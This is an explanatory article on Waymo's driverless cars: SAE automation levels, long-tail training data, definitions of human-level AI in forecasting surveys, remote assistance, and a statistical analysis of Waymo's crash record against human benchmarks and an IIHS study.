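# Driverless cars, large data systems and human-level intelligence

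## What is being compared

Driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, and people who argue about artificial intelligence often cite their record as evidence of how close machines have come to human ability. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the field in the United States. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the cities where it operates. But on November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone six days earlier.

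The two facts are consistent. The 82% figure does not apply to freeway driving, because Waymo's human benchmark, the crash rate expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, covers only surface streets. A crash rate also averages over every mile, and most miles are ordinary. The DMV objected to an uncommon kind of event, cars entering lanes where crews were working, and Waymo replied that these encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. A fleet could keep making this mistake for some time before it affected the injury figures.

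The same difficulty arises with weather forecasters and language models. A good average can hide a particular weakness, and "as good as a human" can mean several things, so the terms need clear definitions first.

### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, set out the usual vocabulary for driving automation in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard defines six levels, each of which divides the work of driving between a person and a system.

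| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Coping when the system fails or reaches its limits | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Person and system | Person | Person | Yes |
| 2 | Partial | System | Person | Person | Yes |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | Person, when alerted | Yes |
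| 4 | High | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | None |

Operating limits, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the places, road types, speeds and weather a system is designed for. The limits can be very tight. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

The manufacturer of a Level 2 system claims only that it helps the driver, who must still watch the road and brake. If a road crew closes two lanes of a freeway at night without notice, the system may steer straight at the cones, and the manufacturer will not have broken any promise.

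At Level 4, nobody in the car has to watch the road. If the freeway is within the system's operating limits, the system must get around the closure or bring the car to a safe stop. A company that doubts its system can exclude freeways or night driving from those limits and still offer Level 4.

Level 5 allows no such exclusion. The system must drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage, which plainly include closed lanes. SAE International lets a Level 5 car pull over and wait only where people couldn't reasonably drive either, such as in a white-out snowstorm, on a flooded road or on glare ice. Level 5, unlike Level 4, therefore covers the whole range of human driving.

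These levels mean little without the operating limits that go with them. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intended to build, so a Level 4 car that drives into a construction zone is still a Level 4 car. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. Level 4 is also not a better grade than Level 3. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, faces a much harder technical problem.

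### Learning from very large data sets

A large data system gets its ability mainly from patterns learned from a very large data set. One example is a weather forecasting program that has learned from decades of past weather. Another is a language model, which is a neural network (a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings). Developers train it on very large amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and take actions. Driverless cars vary in how much their driving depends on this kind of learning.

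A system's training data are the examples it learns from. Developers adjust the system until its answers fit those examples, but a good fit proves little, because the system could have memorised them. It is harder for a system to generalise, which means getting the right answer in cases that the training data did not contain.

A driverless car must decide whether it can safely drive over an object in its lane. Its developers might train it on millions of pictures of boxes, tyres and branches, each labelled with the right answer. If the car then brakes for a box of an unfamiliar colour under a street lamp, it has generalised. But in one of SAE International's illustrations, a car stops for a large empty bag because it judges the bag too large to drive over. A person at a distance looks through the car's cameras, recognises the bag and instructs the car to proceed.

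Developers can add bags to the training data. The trouble is how many other kinds of odd object there are. Some invented figures make the point. Let there be 10,000 kinds, each of which turns up on average once in 10 million miles. A car will almost never meet any particular kind, but it will meet an odd object of some kind every 1,000 miles. If events of one kind occur independently, about once every *M* miles, then the chance that *D* miles of training data contain no example of it is

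$$P(\text{missing}) = e^{-D/M}.$$

With 10 million miles of training data, that chance is about 37%, and the car meets a kind of object absent from its training roughly every 2,700 miles. With 50 million miles of data, the chance falls below 1%, and the interval grows to almost 150,000 miles. More data would solve the problem if every kind were equally common, but some kinds appear only once in a billion miles, and 50 million miles of data will miss about 95% of those.

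Rare situations are kinds of event that are each uncommon in the training data but together common in use. Engineers often call them the "long tail". A system may still cope with a situation missing from its training data. For example, if it has learned generally how light objects move in the wind, it may handle a bag it has never seen. Two systems with the same training data can therefore respond quite differently to the bag, and counting miles will not distinguish them.

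### Three meanings of "human level"

In its most modest sense, "human-level" means that a machine matches people on one task, as pocket calculators did long ago in arithmetic. Waymo's crash comparison is a claim of this kind. Level 5 is too, though it is broad, because it requires everything human drivers can do on the road and nothing else.

In a wider sense, human-level intelligence means that a machine matches people on most tasks that have economic value, such as drafting contracts, keeping accounts or designing bridges. This definition applies however the machine gained the ability to do them.

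Human-level intelligence can also mean learning new tasks as readily as people do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has based a measure of intelligence on this idea. This ability and economic usefulness don't always go together. A machine trained separately on every existing job, with enormous data for each, might still fail when a new job appears. A child can learn a new game in minutes but can't do any job as well as a professional.

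Anyone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI has to choose among these meanings, and the best-known forecasts have chosen differently.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about "high-level machine intelligence". Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption", which means disregarding whether anyone would use the machines. This definition extends the economic meaning from most tasks to all of them. It includes physical work, such as driving a taxi, and sets no condition on how much data the machines needed.

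Researchers in the same survey also estimated when every occupation could be automated. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. But in the December 2024 round, the date to which researchers attached a 50% chance was 56 years later for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The survey team found the size of the gap unclear and thought that differences in definition and framing might account for part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the previous round's gap of more than 69 years among the effects of question framing. Either gap is a good reason to check how a forecast is worded before considering its date.

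The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* lists the conditions for AGI. A commercially available system must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by how people performed in 2025. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

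This definition is also economic. It sets a demanding standard of comparison and excludes physical work, so a perfect driverless car would not bring AGI in this sense any closer. A footnote describes the standard differently, as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is not the same as beating the 90th percentile. The panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so their answers depend partly on how experts will use the term.

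Metaculus, a public forecasting website, includes general robotic capabilities among its conditions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objects that the definition lacks "anything about long-horizon agency or the ability to have novel scientific insights". Long-horizon agency is the ability to carry out long tasks with many steps. On this view, a model could meet Metaculus's conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The Metaculus question is best read as applying the one-task meaning to several chosen abilities at once.

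Another Metaculus question concerns a difficult Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, based its own definition of AGI on that question. The judges try in good faith to identify the machine, and the person is someone in the top 5% who can consult experts. Judges who may ask anything can teach the machine an unfamiliar game and see whether it follows, so a test like this partly covers the learning meaning, but only for learning that fits within a conversation.

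A small poll by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026 came closer. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. Of 103 researchers, 22.3% said such a system already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll. Even this definition doesn't specify how much experience the system may use to reach that level. A machine could meet the AI Impacts, Forecasting Research Institute or Metaculus conditions and still learn far more slowly than a person.

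### Four questions for every case

Four questions apply to each case below: under what limits did the system perform, which people was it compared with, how much human help did it have, and what happened when the situation was new?

Every result comes with limits. For a car, these are its operating limits; for a language model, they include the form of the test and the software around the model. Limits can also change overnight. When the California DMV barred Waymo from freeways, Waymo's cars were allowed on fewer roads, though their ability had not changed. Waymo continued to serve the state's surface streets and has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

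The human standards above include an average driver in Waymo's cities, a "typically skilled" driver, a professional at the 90th percentile and a top-5% generalist with experts on call. A machine can beat one of these and lose badly to another, so saying only that it "beats humans" is almost useless.

The engineers' and the forecasters' definitions treat human help differently. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice while the system does all the driving, from remote driving, in which the person steers or brakes. Only remote driving falls outside driving automation. A car that gets a path around roadworks from a remote assistant can therefore still be Level 4, but it probably wouldn't count as one of AI Impacts' "unaided machines".

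A system that meets something new may handle it, recognise that it cannot and stop or ask for help, or carry on as though nothing were unusual. The last is by far the most worrying, but crash totals do not separate these outcomes. In SAE International's example of a Level 4 car at unannounced roadworks, the car reports that it cannot proceed and waits for a new path. Waymo's cars drove into the roadworks instead. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, as the DMV pointed out, this happened after the company had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. Construction closures were therefore no longer new to Waymo's engineers by November, which makes it harder to blame the failure on missing data alone.

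## How Waymo's driverless cars work and where people still help

Detecting objects and choosing a path are separate jobs in a driverless system. A car that drives into a closed lane may have missed the cones, or it may have detected them and still chosen the wrong path. Even an ordinary manoeuvre needs both jobs. Suppose a Waymo car has to turn left at a green light without an arrow. Americans call this an unprotected left turn, because oncoming traffic has priority and the car must find a gap. A few metres into the side street, a double-parked delivery van blocks most of the lane the car needs.

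### One left turn, step by step

The car carries cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and fine detail, such as the green light and the van's hazard lights, but a single image gives distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their return. If a pulse comes back after time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, the object is at distance

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}.$$

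A laser pulse takes about a third of a microsecond to reach a van 50 metres away and return. Many such echoes give a three-dimensional picture, day or night. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but the change in the echo's frequency gives the speed of an approaching car directly, and fog weakens radio waves much less than laser light.

The car also has a detailed 3D map that Waymo prepared in advance. The map includes road types, bus and taxi lanes and railway crossings, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The software compares the map with the sensor data to work out where the car is and which lanes surround it. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), an Argentine news report, roadworks are hard for these cars partly because a sudden change to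 the road means the map and the sensor data no longer match. The van is an easier case because the lane it stands in still exists, whereas a row of cones can close a lane that is still on the map.

Next, the software uses the measurements to identify the van, three oncoming cars and a woman at the kerb. It tracks each one to estimate its speed and direction. It also has to work out whether the van is queueing or parked, because the car should wait behind a queueing van but may need to pass a parked one. Hazard lights, an open rear door and an empty road ahead all suggest that the van is parked, but none of them proves it. Developers can't write a rule for every combination of clues, so they train neural networks on recorded examples.

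The software must then predict what everyone will do. If the nearest oncoming car is 70 metres away and travelling at 13 metres per second (about 29 miles per hour), it will arrive in 5.4 seconds. A Waymo car that needs 4 seconds to clear the lane would have 1.4 seconds to spare. But if the other driver speeds up to 16 metres per second, the margin shrinks to 0.4 seconds. The software therefore needs to predict several possible futures and assign a probability to each.

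A textbook way to choose between paths is to give each path *a* an expected cost,

$$\text{Cost}(a) = \sum_i p_i \, C(a,i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of future *i* and $C(a,i)$ is how bad path *a* would be in that future. Measure the cost in seconds of delay, and treat a near miss as equal to 1,000 seconds. If waiting for the next gap costs 10 seconds and the other driver has a 5% chance of speeding up, then turning now has an expected cost of 50 and the car should wait. It should turn only if that chance is below 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the prediction: a system that put the chance at half a percent would pull out.

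The van makes the choice harder because the car could complete its turn, meet a cyclist coming the other way past the van, and have to stop with its tail still in the path of oncoming traffic. The software should therefore plan the turn and the pass around the van together, and keep checking the plan against new sensor data as the car moves.

If no safe path appears, the car can wait, request advice or pull over. Engineers call this kind of safe stop a "minimal risk condition". Waymo chooses where to stop using the map and live conditions, such as an open stretch of kerb, and takes parking law and congestion into account. It uses the same method whether the car is dropping off a passenger or dealing with a fault.

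Waymo's engineers specify much of this behaviour themselves. They build each area's traffic laws into the system and design the cars to avoid stopping on railway tracks, even in slow traffic. Recognising objects and predicting movements depend mainly on patterns learned from data, and in that respect a Waymo car is a large data system. The company also trains a "foundation model" for driving, which is related to the language models discussed later. People outside the company can't easily establish how much of the choice of path is learned. When a car enters a coned-off lane, for example, they usually can't tell whether the cause was a gap in the training data, an outdated map or a badly written rule.

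### Where and when the cars may drive

On paper, Waymo's operating limits in California are wide. The limits that the DMV approved in November 2025 cover freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots, at all speed limits and all hours. They allow driving in any rain or fog, though the cars tend to slow down, and exclude only widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo's older Jaguars and its newer Ojai vans have the same limits.

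*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that after the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, the company stopped driverless freeway rides in every other market too. It still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Waymo was still working on its fix for closed lanes when it announced a recall on November 20, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

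Waymo may also tighten the limits for a few hours or days, by time of day, road feature or weather. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting site, storms interrupted the service in the San Francisco Bay Area between November 23 and 25, although the approved limits allow driving in any rain.

Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). In each city, passengers can travel only inside a mapped area. In Los Angeles, that area covered 210 square miles before Waymo extended it in early November, and passengers still cannot ride to or from the main airport. The areas are growing quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions made within about a week.

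Waymo has permission to operate in a much larger area than it serves, so a map of approved areas exaggerates where a person can hail a car. According to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo's latest CPUC data list areas in 18 counties, up from five, but the company has said it will expand into them gradually.

Waymo tests its software in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, and tests components separately. In a simulator, engineers can repeat the same left turn thousands of times, making the oncoming car slightly faster each time. On a closed course, they can stage events too dangerous to try in traffic. Testing on public roads reveals situations that nobody thought to simulate. Waymo also tests types of railway crossing and, where it thinks this appropriate, individual crossings.

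Waymo (2026) explained in March that its software must also meet formal acceptance criteria before deployment. The company's 2025 paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, sets out these criteria. An absence of unreasonable risk is a lower standard than an absence of risk, but any company or regulator would have to settle for something like it. Rare situations are the harder problem. Waymo presumably put the changes it made after the construction-zone incidents in May through this process, yet its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn.

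### What remote assistants do

Suppose the car has turned left and stopped behind the van, but still cannot determine whether it can get around it safely. Its software can request remote assistance. Waymo described what happens next in a letter of February 17, 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry.

The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene, then answers the question or suggests a path. The software can use or reject the advice, and the agent returns to a common pool that serves all the cars. This usually takes seconds. The car's own system controls the driving throughout, and Waymo says the system resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent has answered.

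In one example from the letter, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross the path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space. The agent then proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

Agents do not watch the cars continuously, and Waymo does not use them to prevent imminent collisions. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 30 miles per hour travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, and it would travel farther while the agent reacted.

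Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. Half of its agents work in the United States, at centres in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. The agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them in American road rules. An Event Response Team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions, police officers and towing. Everyone retrains at least every six months.

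The overseas staff have alarmed some politicians. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, called them "remote vehicle operators" and urged the Transportation Secretary to investigate them. Waymo denies that they drive. Its agents cannot take over driving a moving car, but one tool comes close. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained American agent can prompt it to move off the road at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used this tool outside training.

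SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who performs the driving, and this tool is near the boundary. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's guide to remote assistance. Markey's staff reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that other companies have set this boundary in different places.

| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle? | Where they work | One-way signal delay |
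|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Only with the 2 mph tool | United States and Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | United States | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | United States | Up to 333 ms |
| May Mobility | No | United States | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | No | United States | Not disclosed |

All seven companies that Markey questioned claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His staff doubted this because federal investigators had found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent. In the cyclist example, the car's sensors could detect the cyclist and so contradict the suggested path. But a system that requests help because it is unsure what a situation means may have no way to detect a wrong answer.

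### How often the cars need help

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles needed help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance, since the software resolves most of them itself.

According to Hubbard, figures reported under California's rules show that Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote-assistance stops, where the remote team helped a car, in the state from July to September 2026. That is about 4 stops for every 100 rides, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would need help about once a week.

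That is frequent by the standards of a human driver, but the cars still drive for long stretches without help. Helping them also takes few staff. The California total is about 73 stops an hour, so if each took a full minute, one or two people could handle the average load. Waymo needs more because it also operates in other states and because requests can arrive together, as they did when a power cut overloaded the remote team.

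Hubbard found the same rate of stops per mile in the spring and summer quarters. Waymo had told Markey in February that better software had materially reduced requests per mile, and that it expected the improvement to continue. The flat rate does not refute this, because stops are only some of the requests, and Waymo suspended and then resumed freeway driving during those six months, which changed the mix of roads. But if the need for help is fading away, the rate should fall over the coming quarters.

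Waymo also treats the ratio of agents to cars as confidential, though it has published both numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The number of cars on the road per agent must be lower, since some cars are always charging or under repair. The fleet has since grown by about half.

Waymo also withheld its incident logs, its internal manuals and the exact limits on what agents may do. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often agents' advice changes a car's path, or how often bad advice has contributed to a crash or a near miss.

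### Is it autonomous driving?

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, thinks companies have described the technology misleadingly. "It is not autonomous driving," he told Sataua in November. He called it "highly automated", with many people working behind the scenes, and argued that companies would earn more trust by being open about its limitations.

Waymo had taken the opposing view in its February letter to Markey, calling its technology fully autonomous because the car's own system is responsible for all real-time driving. It wrote in *Advice, not control* that agents "provide advice which the system can decide to use or reject".

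Much of this disagreement is about what a word means, and remote advice does not stop a car from being Level 4. Some human work should not count against Waymo either. Sriram reported in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that the ride-hailing firm Lyft maintains, charges and cleans Waymo's cars there, but ordinary taxis need mechanics and cleaners too.

Reimer has the stronger argument where the help concerns the driving itself. Waymo says that a car which loses contact with its agents can continue safely to a suitable place and pull over. That protects the passenger, but a car stuck behind a delivery van still hasn't completed the trip. Remote assistance does little to weaken Waymo's claim if the question is whether the car can avoid a crash without human help. But about 4 stops per 100 rides is a real shortfall for a car meant to do the whole job of a taxi driver.

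### The scale of driverless service

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's November recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The company says it provides more than half a million rides a week, or about 16 per car per day. In May 2024 it provided about 50,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

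The growth is concentrated in a few places. In September 2026, California alone had a record 357,000 rides a week, according to Hubbard. That month, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cited Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens each in Denver and San Antonio. Driverless miles also rise faster than rides when cars travel empty. In California, cars drove 47.9% of their miles from July to September without a passenger.

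In February, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said she expected a million paid rides a week during 2026, according to Sherwood News. By late November the company claimed only "more than half a million". Waymo also reportedly aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To meet the 2026 target, it would have to add more than 3,500 cars in a month.

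Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also carry passengers in driverless vehicles in Chinese cities and have expanded into the Gulf states. Waymo, a competitor, suggested to Markey that some Chinese companies use remote driving. Amazon's Zoox carries people in vehicles of its own design and told Markey in March that it operated under a federal exemption for demonstrations. Its remote staff can suggest a path but cannot drive. Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage and also typically have remote staff, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Aurora (2026), which runs trucks without drivers, has remote specialists working 12-hour shifts in Texas and Pennsylvania. Aurora designed its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers their requests.

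## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had been in about 182 crashes with a reported injury over 271.3 million miles. Judging that record requires comparing it with the number of such crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. Nobody can observe that number, so Waymo's researchers estimate it, and the company's 82% figure depends as much on their estimate as on the cars' crash count.

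### Building the human benchmark

The researchers take the number of crashes that police recorded in the counties where Waymo operates and divide it by the miles people drove there. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. American police records average about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so comparing Waymo's cars with a simple count of crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

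Two adjustments then raise the benchmark. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers divide the recorded rate by 0.68, which increases it by 47%. Waymo's crashes need no correction, because a federal rule called the Standing General Order requires the company to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. The correction is reasonable but crude, because it uses a national estimate, reporting habits may differ between cities, and Waymo could not easily calculate a margin of error for it.

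The other adjustment concerns where the cars drive. Passengers mostly want to travel in dense districts, where crashes are more frequent. The researchers divide each city into cells of about half a square mile and give each cell's human crash rate a weight equal to its share of Waymo's miles. In simplified form, the injury benchmark is

$$B = \frac{1}{0.68}\sum_i w_i \, \frac{c_i}{m_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles in cell *i*, $c_i$ is the number of vehicles in police-recorded injury crashes there, and $m_i$ is the distance people drove there. In data up to July 2024, this weighting raised the benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, according to release notes from Waymo (2025).

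These choices considerably affect the size of Waymo's advantage. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% would fall to 74%. If the weighting had the same effect today as in 2024, removing it too would leave about 66%. Both adjustments are well justified, but a reader who rejected them would still conclude that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers.

### The results to June 2026

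The benchmark now stands at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Over the whole distance, that gives

$$271.3 \times 3.77 \approx 1{,}023 \quad\text{expected}, \qquad 271.3 \times 0.67 \approx 182 \quad\text{observed},$$

a difference of 841.

San Francisco strongly influences this result. Its benchmark is 6.71, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, so it accounts for more than half of the expected crashes but only 30% of the miles. Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco, 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. The overall percentage will therefore shift as the company enters new cities, even if its cars drive as they do now.

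Crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle are also 82% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. This comparison is a useful check because Waymo doesn't adjust it for unreported crashes. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes varies widely with the kind of crash.

| Kind of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
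| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Side to side, such as sideswipes | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end crashes, and a driver can do little about being hit from behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal reports from all driverless operators between 2021 and 2024. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often. This ratio would make driverless cars look safer than they are if their abrupt braking caused people to hit them. Jang found no sign of that, though the check was indirect.

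Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than expected of human drivers, or 55 fewer. Those figures imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Chance can strongly affect a count that small. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, a count of 3 is compatible at the 95% level with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8. Compared with 58 expected crashes, that range means a reduction of between 85% and 99%, if the benchmark is exact.

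The count could also rise, because Waymo marks the severity of these injuries as "unknown" until it receives the police report, which it has to request. But even three more serious crashes would leave the reduction at about 90%.

### An outside check

Critics have called for more independent evaluation of Waymo's crash data, which come largely from the company (Quartz, 2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published one such evaluation, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, the study removed trivial crashes from the driverless total rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total.

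Comparing raw federal reports with police records would make driverless cars look far worse than they are, because the federal reports include many minor crashes that police records leave out. Until June 2025, companies had to report crashes that caused any damage, while the usual threshold for a police report was $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Even now, 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reports changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mile per hour.

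Teoh and colleagues began with 977 separate incidents from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded events on private property, events with a human driving and events that were not crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They read the company's written account of each of the remaining 736 incidents and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion.

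The study counted 159 crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. It kept all the doubtful ones, which counts against the driverless cars. Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of the 159 crashes. No other company published its driverless mileage, so the study gives crash rates only for Waymo.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by then. People had driven about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years, again without freeways. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

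| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is based on too few crashes to mean much. Waymo had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. If Waymo had had one fewer, the table would show a crash rate 48% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

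The discrepancy is more serious in San Francisco, where the institute found a 35% reduction and Waymo found 90%. Part of the gap arises because California's police records miss many crashes without injuries, which makes human drivers there look safer. For injury crashes alone, the institute's figures give a 76% reduction. Teoh and colleagues also used the human rate for the whole urban region, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself. Their human rate for injury crashes is 1.27 per million miles, and correcting it for unreported crashes would raise it only to 1.87, compared with Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from comparing different streets. The institute's region is too broad, but Waymo's 90% depends heavily on the weighting.

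The study is also not fully independent of Waymo. It relies on Waymo's own mileage data and on accounts that the companies wrote, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier published guidance on such studies with Waymo researchers. Jang tested the same approach by having the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply a written version of the "reasonable person" rule. The model rated 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, close to the institute's 21.6%.

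Jang also found that in 46% of the crashes for which the federal form named a police agency, the account never mentioned the police and the model answered "not reportable". People who read the same accounts could make the same mistake, though the institute's researchers counted every crash with an inflated airbag. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, and the researchers would have to have missed more than two-thirds of that number to change the conclusion.

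### Why deaths remain unsettled

The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. That national rate includes freeways and country roads. The institute's data, which are closer to Waymo's conditions, show 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over the 222 billion human miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At this rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes.

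Statisticians have a shortcut, the "rule of three", for a fleet that has had no deaths at all. At a true rate of *R* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is $e^{-Rn}$, the same formula as for events missing from training data. That chance falls to 5% when *Rn* is about 3. A fleet with no deaths in *n* miles can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any death rate above

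$$R_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers, whose death rate they put at 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven almost that far. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, a fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles. At Waymo's current pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, that would take more than 40 years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

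The rule of three doesn't apply to Waymo, because at least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off, according to the Arizona Daily Star. A later death, in Dallas in August 2026, isn't in the data, which ends in June. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Neither account suggests that the Waymo car caused the death, but Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, both for its own cars and for human drivers.

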